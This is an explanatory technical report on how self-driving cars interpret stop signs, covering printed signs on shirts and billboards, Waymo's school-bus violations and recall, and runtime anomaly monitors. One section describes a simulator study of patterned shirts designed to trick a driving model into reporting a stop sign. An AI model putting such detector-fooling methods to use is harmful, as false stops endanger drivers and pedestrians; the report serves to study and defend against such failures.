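Cotton reflects lidar pulses much more weakly than the coating on a road sign does. Carscoops suggests that the shirt worked less well at night because it was less reflective. That makes sense for a camera, since a real sign looks much brighter than a shirt in headlights. But lidar supplies its own light, so the shirt's return would have been just as weak by day, when the shirt did work. The Waymos of 2024 therefore either had no rule to reject every sign with a weak return, or were stopping for Carr himself rather than for the sign on his shirt.

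A car can't use reflectivity to tell a posted sign from a real one that a road crew is carrying on a truck. Mud or snow can also weaken the reflection from a sign that the car has to obey.

A car could use the rectangle around a billboard to tell that a sign inside it is only a picture. But a real sign can stand between the camera and a billboard, and Jalopnik warns that a car trained to ignore signs on billboards might ignore the real one too.

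Lazar and colleagues' system identifies what they call embedded signs, such as a speed-limit disc inside an information board. It marks a sign as embedded if its box in the image lies entirely inside the box of a larger sign, the centres of the two signs are close together in three dimensions, and both face nearly the same way. The distance condition is meant to exclude a sign that merely appears in front of the larger one.

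The rule has a precision and recall of 0.99 on the company's test data, but it was designed for signs within signs. It would not mark the sign on Carr's shirt as embedded, because a person isn't a parent sign. It would mark a sign pictured on a billboard only if the system treated the billboard as a sign. A planner also can't ignore every embedded sign, because the speed limit disc on an information board may show the real limit.

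The rule would need a different distance measure for billboards. On a billboard 14 metres wide, a picture of a stop sign near the edge might be 6 metres from the centre, while a real stop sign standing directly in front of the centre might be only 5 metres from it. The distance to the billboard's surface separates the two better, since it is zero for the picture and 5 metres for the real sign.

The direction a sign faces helps the car ignore a stop sign meant for the cross street. It is almost no help with pictures of signs on billboards, which advertisers turn towards drivers, or on the shirt of someone who wants the car to detect them.

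Lazar and colleagues tested two ways of deciding whether a sign applies to the road ahead. A rule that accepted any sign within 5 metres of a lane found 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs it accepted were relevant. When they also required the sign to lie inside an area drawn from the lanes, that share rose to 64%, and the rule still found 89% of the relevant signs. This stricter rule would reject a sign pictured on a billboard in a field, but it would accept one on the shirt of a man at the kerb or on a truck in the lane ahead.

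**Agreement with the map.** A car can't dismiss a sign just because it is missing from the map, but the map can help with a billboard, which stays in one place. After Weedman's first unnecessary stop, a fleet operator could have marked the billboard on the map as a picture of a sign. The mark should apply only to that billboard, because a road crew may later put up a real sign beside it. Someone also has to remove the mark when the advertisement changes.

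Jalopnik suggests adding something like a QR code to real signs so that cars can verify them. A photograph of a sign would also show the code, so the code would need to include the sign's location for the car to compare with its own. Cities would still have to replace or relabel every sign, and until they finished, a car could not safely ignore signs without a code.

### A shirt in Qualcomm's system

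Lazar and colleagues describe their system in enough detail to work out roughly how it would handle a picture of a sign on a shirt, though they didn't test it on shirts.

The system combines lidar points from several successive moments into maps of depth and reflectivity that line up with the camera image. Its network then gives more weight to image features where reflectivity is high, which makes signs easier to find, especially small ones. Adding lidar raised the detector's average precision from 0.62 with the camera alone to 0.65, and from 0.46 to 0.51 for small signs. But a weak lidar return doesn't rule out a sign, so the detector could still mistake a clear picture on a nearby shirt for a real one.

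The sign on the shirt has no parent sign, so the software would not mark it as embedded, and if the wearer is at the kerb, the sign is close enough to the lane to count as relevant. The software might still reject it by accident, because it assumes that a sign with a weak lidar return is facing away and ignores it. It could reject a real sign covered in snow for the same reason.

The system's miss ratio of 0.49% doesn't help to settle how it handles pictures. Lazar and colleagues define it as

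$$\text{miss ratio} = \frac{FN}{TP + FN}$$

where $FN$ is the number of real signs that the system missed and $TP$ the number that it found. False signs don't appear in the formula. A detector that reported every octagon in sight, including the ones on shirts, could have a perfect score.

The 0.49% may or may not include heavily hidden signs, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers filtered them out. If they did, the filter was imprecise. Their classifier found 92% of the signs that were at least partly hidden, but when it estimated how much was hidden, in steps of 25%, it correctly identified only 36% of the signs in the 75% class.

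Human annotators listed the real signs, so a sign that both they and the system overlooked wouldn't count as a miss. The researchers acknowledge this problem for distant signs in the dark, where they report a miss ratio of 0.17%, compared with 0.67% by day. The ratio was 0.32% in cities and 1.16% on highways.

The miss ratio also excludes errors made after detection. The relevance rule wrongly dismisses 11% of the signs that apply to the car, more than 20 times the miss ratio. The figures come from different tests and the rule is only one part of the system, but wrongly dismissing a sign is as dangerous as failing to detect it. Qualcomm keeps the data private, so outsiders can't check how often the car dismisses signs it has detected, or rerun the test with hidden signs counted separately.

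### Patterned shirts in a simulator

Carr's shirt showed an obvious stop sign. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shirt could stop a car without looking like a stop sign to people. In the CARLA simulator, they removed the stop sign from a junction and had pedestrians there wear a flower print with a hidden pattern designed to make a detector report a stop sign.

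The researchers tested SimLingo, a driving model that was also used in the tests with snow and stickers on stop signs. They chose it because it was the only one of 27 available models that stopped properly at stop signs and kept driving where there were none. They ran each situation ten times and counted a run as a success only if the car came to a complete stop while the model was reporting a stop sign rather than a pedestrian.

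| Shirts | One person, standing | One person, walking | Two people, standing | Two people, walking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ordinary flower print | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Flower print with the pattern | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

One person never stopped the car, which the researchers attribute to the small size of a shirt compared with a road sign. Two people stopped it in half the runs, but only when they walked alongside it. With ten runs each, the difference between five stops and none is probably real. The difference between the pattern and the ordinary flower print is much less certain, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. A pair in blank shirts also stopped the car once, so not all five stops can be attributed to the pattern.

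A single shirt did increase the model's false detections. With nobody at the junction, SimLingo detected a nonexistent stop sign an average of 6 times per run, perhaps because it associates junctions with stop signs. The average rose to 10 with one person in a blank shirt, 18 with the patterned shirt and 19 with the ordinary flower print. The car still didn't stop, so a test that counted only false detections would have exaggerated the danger.

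According to the researchers, walking beside the car kept the shirts in view for longer, so the car slowed earlier and was more likely to stop. Time in view probably matters, but the number of detections doesn't explain the result. Two people standing still in patterned shirts produced more stop-sign reports per run than two people walking (26 against 22), but never stopped the car. SimLingo also reported pedestrians less often when the pair walked, which may have made a difference.

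This doesn't contradict Carr's videos, because the researchers didn't test a shirt with an ordinary picture of a stop sign. SimLingo is also a research model with one camera, while a Waymo has several kinds of sensor and was trained on workers with paddles. Some cars might respond to a false sign even if they detected it only briefly, because three of the four production cars in Wang and colleagues' rooftop tests kept a sign in memory for at least a minute.

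## Real stop orders given by people and school buses

Unlike the stop sign on Carr's shirt, a stop sign is a legal order when a crossing guard holds it up, when a road worker turns it towards traffic, or when it swings out from the side of a stopped school bus. A self-driving car has to work out whether the order is in force and whether it applies to the car's own lane.

### What makes a movable sign binding

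NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo, defines a traffic control device by its main purpose, which is to give road users an instruction, a warning or guidance. The definition expressly includes the signs and signals on a school bus. It does not cover a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, even an accurate one, because the shirt is mainly clothing.

A police officer's raised hand is binding even without a sign, because the law gives officers the power to direct traffic. US states commonly extend that power to crossing guards and road workers. The same gesture from a pedestrian is only a request, so the car has to infer the person's role from a uniform, a bright vest, or a position beside a crossing or roadworks. None of these is proof, since anyone can buy a vest and a guard may wear a raincoat over hers.

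The side of the road a road worker stands on also matters. The worker's paddle usually has STOP on one face and SLOW on the other. While the worker shows SLOW to approaching traffic, drivers coming out of the roadworks behind the worker see STOP. A detector in one of their cars would be correct to report a stop sign facing the car, but the car has to work out which stream of traffic the worker controls to know that it can keep going.

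For school buses, the duty to stop also depends on the state. According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), all 50 states require traffic in both directions to stop for a loading bus on a two-lane road without a median, but their laws differ on four-lane roads and roads with medians. An oncoming car may therefore have to stop for a bus in one state but not on a similar road in another. Because the detector can't determine whether the car must stop, the planner needs the state's rule, the number of lanes and whether the road has a median, all of which a map can store.

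### What the car has to recognise

Each of these orders has a beginning and an end, and the car has to recognise both.

| Order | What puts it in force | What ends it | What can mislead the car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing guard's paddle | The guard holds it up to the car's lane | The guard lowers it and everyone has cleared the car's path | A paddle hanging at the guard's side |
| Road worker's paddle | The worker turns the STOP face to the lane | The worker turns it to SLOW or waves the car on | The STOP face seen from behind the worker |
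| Officer's hand | The officer holds up a palm to the car | The officer waves the lane on or stops directing traffic | A gesture meant for another lane |
| School bus | Its red lights flash or its stop arm swings out | The lights stop and the arm folds back | An arm folded flat against a moving bus |

An officer's hand also overrides a green light, so the car may have to disregard a signal that it has detected perfectly.

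One camera frame is rarely enough to identify a gesture, because a raised palm may be an order to stop or the start of a wave. Software commonly locates the person's joints in each frame, then classifies the joints' movement over a second or two. If the person is holding a stop paddle, the software also has to link the sign to the hand holding it.

Test results for such software depend on whom the developers test it on. If clips of the same officer are in both the training set and the test set, the software may have learned that officer's habits. A fairer test uses only people and junctions that are not in the training set, because a driverless car will keep encountering guards its developers never filmed. Lazar and colleagues' sign detector lost almost a third of its average precision when they tested it on data from other countries, even though signs follow national standards and officers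 can differ widely in how they wave the same lane through.

A single accuracy figure would also not show which mistakes the software makes. If it misreads five gestures in a hundred, the car could be stopping when a guard has waved it on, which wastes some time, or it could be mistaking orders to stop for permission to go and driving at the people the guard is protecting.

### The first violations and the recall

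On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off, and then passed the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered earlier similar incidents highly likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

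More cases came from Austin, where the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said Waymos treated a school bus like a stop sign, and some didn't stop at all.

Waymo explained one cause in the recall report it filed with NHTSA on 10 December. The planner has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. These features had not caused this problem until a software release of 20 August changed how the car predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to clear the road, even though a bus with its red lights flashing does not need room to move.

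The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over getting out of the way.

Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by about 20 November, so at least seven of those either had another cause or had not yet been linked to the fault. The count from Atlanta's schools starts in May 2025, and any cases before the August release must have had another cause.

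### Violations after the fix

On 5 November, Waymo told the Austin district that its software updates were in place. In a memo of 20 November, the district's lawyer counted five violations since that announcement. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but that delay can't explain the later violations. Blad describes a Waymo that drove through an opposing lane on 19 December while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus, and there were further violations on 12 and 14 January.

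News reports give different totals for Austin, mostly because they date from different weeks. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, cited 19 incidents from a letter, apparently the 20 November memo, in which the district asked Waymo to suspend service during school hours. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* gives the totals for both cities on 5 December.

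| Date of count | Austin | Atlanta | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 20 November 2025 | 19 | Not given | Topka |
| 5 December 2025 | 20 | 6 | CBS News |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Not given | School Transportation News |
| Late January 2026 | 23 | 9 | Blad |

The last two Austin figures are out of order, so at least one of them is slightly wrong or the district revised its list.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo described its work with the district that month as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests Waymo thought recognition needed work too, although the recall had attributed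 the problem to the planner.

Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service during school hours, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers". In January he said that the cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that none of the incidents had involved a collision.

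Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, down from at least 10,000 before the camera programme. But comparing human drivers with Waymo requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met, and the "encounters" in Peña's figure may include moving buses.

Pickford, speaking for the district, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo had paid each ticket on time. A fine may change a human driver's habits, but a fleet keeps repeating an error until engineers find the cause and change the software. One repair also won't prevent violations that have a different cause.

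### The wrong answer from remote assistance

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. On 3 March it released a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which describes one of the Austin violations.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The road has two lanes each way and a turning lane but no divider, and Texas law required oncoming traffic to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

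The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind the Waymo followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. The lights may have played a part, because a strobe is dark most of the time. If the lamps were lit for a tenth of the time, someone who glanced at them ten independent times would have a 35% chance of never seeing them lit ($0.9^{10}$). But the stop arms were out the whole time. Other vehicles driving past may also have made the bus look inactive.

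The question was also poorly designed because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean either that it wasn't a school bus or that its lights were off. Asking "Is the stop arm out?" would have given the agent one visible thing to check.

NHTSA had seen this risk almost six weeks earlier, when it asked Waymo in a letter of 3 December to explain the role of remote assistance and how the car or the staff decided that the car could pass a stopped bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistance.

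### Seeing the signal, interpreting it or holding the stop

The fault in the recall was mainly that the car did not stay stopped. It recognised enough to slow down or stop for the bus, but its planner then moved it on. The Atlanta car also stopped first. The body of the bus would have hidden the stop arm on its left side from the side street, but the car later drove right past that arm without stopping again.

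On 12 January, the car stopped and waited for an answer, so the November fix may have worked. Its software could not determine whether the signals were active, which was a failure to detect or interpret them, and the agent then answered incorrectly. But the software also allowed one wrong answer to end a correct stop while the arms were still out.

If Waymos treat a school bus like a stop sign, as Hafezizadeh said, they are misinterpreting its signals. A driver who stops at an ordinary stop sign may go once the way is clear, even though that isn't allowed while a school bus is still signaling to stop. The cars that he said never stopped may have failed to detect the signals or misinterpreted them. Outsiders can't tell which without Waymo's recordings.

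### The query of November 2026

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reports that a Waymo illegally passed another loading school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026 and that the NTSB added the case to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

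The districts' published counts look quite different from NHTSA's. Together, the districts had reported 26 violations by 5 December and 32 or 33 by late January, most of them from before the fix. Unless NHTSA counts incidents differently, it must know of many that the districts never announced, perhaps from Waymo's own reports. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on NHTSA's opening document, reports that the agency has kept both the manufacturer's count and the total confidential.

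Most of the incidents came after the fix, but the period before it was much shorter, so this doesn't prove that the fix failed. To judge whether it did, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the fix, which it asked Waymo in its December letter.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is consistent with the last publicly reported case, which was on 25 March. But the lack of citations is limited evidence of improvement, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or an officer records it and someone issues the ticket. The first event that Waymo traced to the recalled software, on 22 September 2025, led to no citation.

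### Weighing a missed order against a false stop

A car must stop for a crossing guard's stop sign but not for one printed on a shirt, so it can't ignore or obey every sign it sees on a person. Better recognition will reduce the number of doubtful cases but won't eliminate them, so the developer also has to decide what the car should do when it isn't sure.

Let $p$ be the probability that a real order to stop applies to the car, $C_m$ the cost of missing such an order and $C_f$ the cost of stopping for nothing. The car should stop if

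$$p \cdot C_m > (1 - p) \cdot C_f$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{1}{1 + C_m/C_f}$$

On a quiet street beside a school, missing a real stop order might be 100 times as bad as a false stop, so the car should stop whenever $p$, the probability that the order is real, is above about 1%. On a fast road with traffic close behind, missing an order might be only twice as bad, so the car should stop only when $p$ is above 33%.

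The detector's score is only one part of $p$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the detector is 95% sure it sees an octagon on a man's chest, and that there is a 2% chance that someone wearing a sign that way is really directing traffic. Then $p$ is 1.9%, so the car should stop on the school street but keep driving on the fast road. A person in a bright vest who holds a paddle out towards the lane might have a 90% chance of really directing traffic. With the same detector score, $p$ is then about 86%, and the car should stop on either road.

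The Waymos that stopped for Carr may therefore have made a defensible choice, even if their software rated the shirt as very probably meaningless.

Stopping at the slightest doubt isn't always safe. The danger of a false stop depends heavily on how hard the car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour), 20 metres apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at about 3.5. If it brakes at 7, the driver behind would need almost 11, which is more than tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

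A false stop can also endanger the people it was supposed to protect. Where the law doesn't require oncoming traffic to stop for a school bus, a car that stops anyway may encourage a child to cross in front of it. The drivers in the next lane are still moving, and the stopped car may hide the child from them.

If the car slows early, as it can for a sign missing from its map, a false alarm is less dangerous and the car has more time to see whether the guard raises the paddle.

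A threshold as low as 1% is also hard to put into practice. In Vassilev and colleagues' tests of five detectors, every score below 0.20 was set to zero. Detector scores aren't probabilities, but a car that discards weak evidence this way can't act on a 1% chance. The developer would need thousands of examples of guards, workers and printed shirts to check that about one in a hundred of the cases rated at 1% is a real order.

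The rule also applies to ending a stop. Suppose that a car waiting for a school bus thinks it equally likely that the signals are on or off, and that remote assistance gives the right answer 98% of the time in either case. If an agent answers "No" when asked whether the signals are on, there is a 2% chance that they are. At 100 to 1, that is too high for the car to go. A second agent watching the same poor video would help less than an independent check would. The car does better to wait until it detects that the lights have stopped and the arm has folded back, and to ignore any "No" from staff while the arm is still out.

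## Software that tries to notice unfamiliar scenes

The Waymo that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January sent a request for help because its software could not determine whether the bus's signals were active. A car that detects a stop sign on a billboard may send no such request, because its detector's confidence score is high. Developers therefore add a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the driving system as it operates and raises an alarm when the system's output may be unreliable.

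Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The true positive rate is the share of real anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal scenes that raise one. Most monitors compute a score for each scene and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Choosing that threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing a detector's threshold.

### Low confidence as a warning

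The cheapest monitor uses numbers that the network already produces. Many classifiers give each class $c$ a raw score $z_c$, then turn the raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest class probability is below a threshold. This can work for a half-covered sign, because several classes may fit the visible part about equally well.

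Checking the network's highest probability works badly for a kind of sign that isn't on its list. The probabilities have to add up to 1 across the listed classes, which leaves nothing for "none of these". If a network has three classes and gives a familiar sign raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 94%. An unfamiliar panel might fit all three classes much less well and get scores of 1, −2 and −3, but the highest probability would still be 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

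In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a sign reader called Edge-TSR on video from Indian roads at night. One network finds the signs and another assigns each to one of 41 classes. The system found and correctly labelled 75% of signs in dense city traffic, but only 37% in a separate video that showed familiar signs in unusual shapes or materials and kinds of sign outside the 41 classes.

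The smaller average size of the signs in the unfamiliar video can't explain most of the drop, because Edge-TSR got 62% right on dark rural roads, where the signs were smaller still. The researchers identify the main failure as misclassifying unknown signs with high confidence. A monitor that looks for low confidence can't catch those errors.

Edge-TSR also smooths its labels over time. It locks a label that appears in at least three of the last five readings with a high enough average confidence, and replaces it only when another label appears as often with clearly higher confidence. Without locking, accuracy in city traffic fell from 75% to 65%, and the share of consecutive frames in which a sign's label changed rose from 0.7% to 2.2%. But frequent label changes are a useful clue that a sign is unfamiliar, so a monitor should check the labels before they are smoothed.

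### Distance from familiar scenes

Another approach compares the whole scene with scenes that the car has handled safely. A neural network summarises an image as a list of numbers, called features or an embedding. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features $f$ of a new image lie from the average $\mu$ of ordinary images, taking into account how much ordinary images vary:

$$D(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

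Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A value 5 away from the average is common for the first feature but very unusual for the second.

A scene can be close to the overall average of the training images and still be unfamiliar. Koopman's damp road, for example, lies between the dry and wet training images, so it could be close to that average even though the network had never trained on a damp road. Elhafsi and colleagues fitted several clusters instead of one, which reduces this problem.

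A nearest-match monitor avoids averages altogether. It stores the embedding $e_i$ of every normal scene and compares the new scene's embedding $e_t$ with the most similar one:

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^T e_t}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A perfect match therefore scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher.

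In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) set the alarm threshold by scoring each stored scene against only the others, since it would match itself perfectly. They chose the value that 95% of the scores did not exceed, so about 5% of similar normal scenes should raise a false alarm.

These methods measure how unusual a scene looks, and a junction that has lost its stop sign looks ordinary. Even if the stored images include one of the same junction from the day before, with the sign in place, the new image may match it closely because only the sign is missing.

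### Disagreement among models

A developer can also train several networks on the same data and measure how much they disagree. If model $m$ out of $M$ gives a stop sign the score $p_m$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average score, the variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar{p})^2$$

If two of five models give a half-hidden sign a score of 0.9 and the other three give it zero, the standard deviation is 0.44, which should raise an alarm. The standard deviation is zero if all five give a sign on a billboard 0.95, or if all five find nothing on an empty post. Agreement can increase as the models get worse, as it did with the altered sign in Vassilev and colleagues' tests.

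Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. A method called SCOD gets a similar warning from a single network by estimating how much its output would change if its weights were slightly different but still fit the training data almost as well.

| Monitor | Missing sign | Partly hidden sign | Printed sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest class probability | No alarm, because there is nothing to classify | Often an alarm, if the monitor can read scores below the detector's threshold | Usually no alarm, because the score is high |
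| Mahalanobis distance or nearest match | Usually no alarm, because junctions without signs are common | An alarm only if the obstruction looks unusual | An occasional alarm |
| Disagreement among models | No alarm, because every model finds nothing | An alarm if only some models find the sign | Usually no alarm, because the models agree |
| Language model | No alarm, unless its input includes the map | An alarm if the scene description mentions the obstruction | Often an alarm, if the description says where the sign appears |

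None of these monitors can be relied on to notice a missing sign from the image alone.

### The 2023 billboard test

A person can easily tell that a stop sign on a billboard is only a picture. Elhafsi and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the same from a written description of the scene.

Twice a second, a detector called OWL-ViT turned the simulated camera image into a list of objects and their locations. OWL-ViT can look for anything described in words, not only a fixed list of classes. The researchers put the list of objects into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI language model, and asked whether each object was common, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The prompt included a worked example about a pedestrian with a green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

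The monitor can't catch a missing sign because the model considers only the objects on the list, and a missing sign never gets on the list. Adding "the map shows a stop sign here" to the prompt might help.

The researchers staged 16 encounters with pictures of stop signs on billboards or posters, as well as trucks carrying traffic lights and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat. They compared the language model with SCOD and Mahalanobis distance.

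| Monitor | Billboards caught | Trucks with lights caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms on billboard routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% |
| SCOD | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 11% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 30% |

At these rates, the language model caught 15 of the 16 billboards, SCOD two and Mahalanobis distance five. The last column covers the parts of those drives when no billboard was in view.

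On the billboard routes, the language model caught far more billboards than SCOD and raised only slightly more false alarms, even though the researchers set no limit on its false alarms. They limited SCOD and Mahalanobis distance to false alarms on 5% of ordinary observations. This difference may make the comparison look unfair, because the language model raised false alarms on 46% of observations on routes with ordinary traffic lights.

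The scoring was generous to all three monitors, because a single alarm at any point while the billboard was in view counted as a success. If a billboard stayed in view for five seconds, a monitor had ten chances to catch it, and one that raised alarms at random on 14% of checks would catch 78% of such billboards. SCOD had nearly as many false alarms as the language model but caught only two billboards, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the language model's result, though it may have helped.

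Most of the language model's mistakes came from errors in the scene description. OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when there was no billboard. When the researchers supplied correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly, and its false-alarm rate on the traffic-light routes fell from 46% to 15%.

Some of the software's reasoning was also unreliable. It dismissed one picture of a stop sign because the car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Changing the order of the objects in the description reversed that answer.

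The language model was poor at catching ordinary detector errors, such as a misclassified object. It raised an alarm for 9% of them, compared with 80% for SCOD. However, the researchers had loosened SCOD's threshold for this test, and it also raised false alarms on 46% of correct outputs. The language model raised false alarms on 42% of correct outputs, so it was much more likely to raise an alarm when the detector was right than when it was wrong. It received only a separate description of the scene, so it could not compare that description with the car's detections.

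A developer could use both monitors, since SCOD catches errors in the detector and the language model catches misleading scenes. But the car would have to handle false alarms from both.

### A second test with GPT-4o

Ronecker and colleagues returned to these simulated scenes in 2025. They gave the images directly to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, so errors in a written description could no longer mislead it. The model raised an alarm on 12% of the frames with stop-sign billboards and on 3% of the normal frames in that test.

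The researchers also tried nearest-match methods on parts of an image. One divided each picture into 256 patches and compared them with patches from normal scenes. It flagged 4% of the billboard frames and 33% of the normal ones, so a flagged frame was less likely to show a billboard than an unflagged one. A patch from the middle of a printed stop sign looks much like a patch from a real one, and comparing patches separately doesn't reveal that the sign is on a billboard.

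Another version first outlined each object, then averaged the patches inside the outline. With a filter that removed small isolated detections, it flagged 17% of billboard frames, the highest rate in the test. But it also flagged 11% of normal frames, so its alarms were weak evidence. It did better with trucks carrying traffic lights, flagging 54% of those frames compared with 17% of normal ones.

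In the 2023 study, one alarm per appearance was enough for credit, while the 2025 study scored every frame, so the fall from 0.94 to 0.12 doesn't mean that GPT-4o was worse than the older language model. A monitor with an independent 12% chance of flagging each frame would score 0.12 under the 2025 method. If the billboard is in view for ten frames, the same monitor has a 72% chance of raising at least one alarm, so it would score 0.72 under the 2023 method.

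Neither study measured whether the alarm comes in time. A car needs the warning before it brakes for the billboard, but an alarm raised after the car had stopped would count as a success in both studies. A better test would set a deadline, as Vassilev and colleagues did for detecting real signs.

GPT-4o classified one billboard as normal because it "provides an important safety reminder about stopping". That description is reasonable, but it misses the danger that the car will brake for the billboard. The monitor has to predict how the car will respond to a scene, and the prompt contained no information about the car's detector or planner. In another scene, GPT-4o raised an alarm about a truck carrying traffic lights because the truck seemed badly aligned. An alarm like that counts as a success in the results, but it wouldn't make the planner ignore the lights.

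Developers now have much newer models than these studies used. The images also came from a simulator, and the models had trained mostly on real photographs. The 12% is therefore a poor guide to how well a current model would do with a real camera, though the difference between describing a billboard and predicting the car's mistake would still matter.

### A fast check before a slow one

An accurate answer is of little use if it comes too late. Sinha and colleagues measured an average of 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 to reason through a scene over an internet connection. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers about 250 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, during which the same car would cover about 42 metres.

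The researchers therefore split the work between two monitors. A fast one compares the scene with the store of normal scenes and checks only whether it is unusual. If it flags the scene, a slower language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and how to respond. On a small onboard computer, describing the scene and computing its embedding with MPNet, a small language model, took about 0.05 seconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels less than a metre.

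They tested several fast monitors on the simulated billboards and trucks from 2023.

| Fast monitor | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPNet | Corrected scene description | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral | Corrected scene description | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP | Camera image | 86% | 5% |

Mistral, a much larger language model than MPNet, did best, but only because the researchers had corrected OWL-ViT's scene descriptions by adding missed objects and removing false ones. With the original descriptions, Mistral's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%. A real car would have to use the uncorrected descriptions. CLIP, which was trained on images and text together, needed no description, so its result is closer to what a car could achieve.

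CLIP's weakness was unfamiliar routes. Its false alarm rate was 5% when its store included normal images from the same routes, but rose to 57% when the researchers removed those routes, because CLIP classified unfamiliar streets as anomalies. Mistral's rate rose to 19%. A monitor's error rates can therefore stop applying on new roads, where a monitor is most needed.

Software can also run more slowly on the road than in the laboratory. Mishra and colleagues tested Edge-TSR on a 55-minute, 26-kilometre drive. Detection and tracking took 66 milliseconds per processed frame, compared with 37 in offline tests. They suspect that the camera, data logging and changes in processor speed contributed. A monitor that shares a car's computer with other software may slow down in the same way.

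### Six false alarms a minute

Even a 5% false positive rate produces many false alarms when the monitor runs continuously. At two checks a second, or 120 a minute, it would produce six false alarms a minute, or 360 an hour. At the language model's 46% rate on ordinary traffic-light routes, there would be 55 a minute, and at CLIP's 57% rate on unfamiliar routes, there would be 68.

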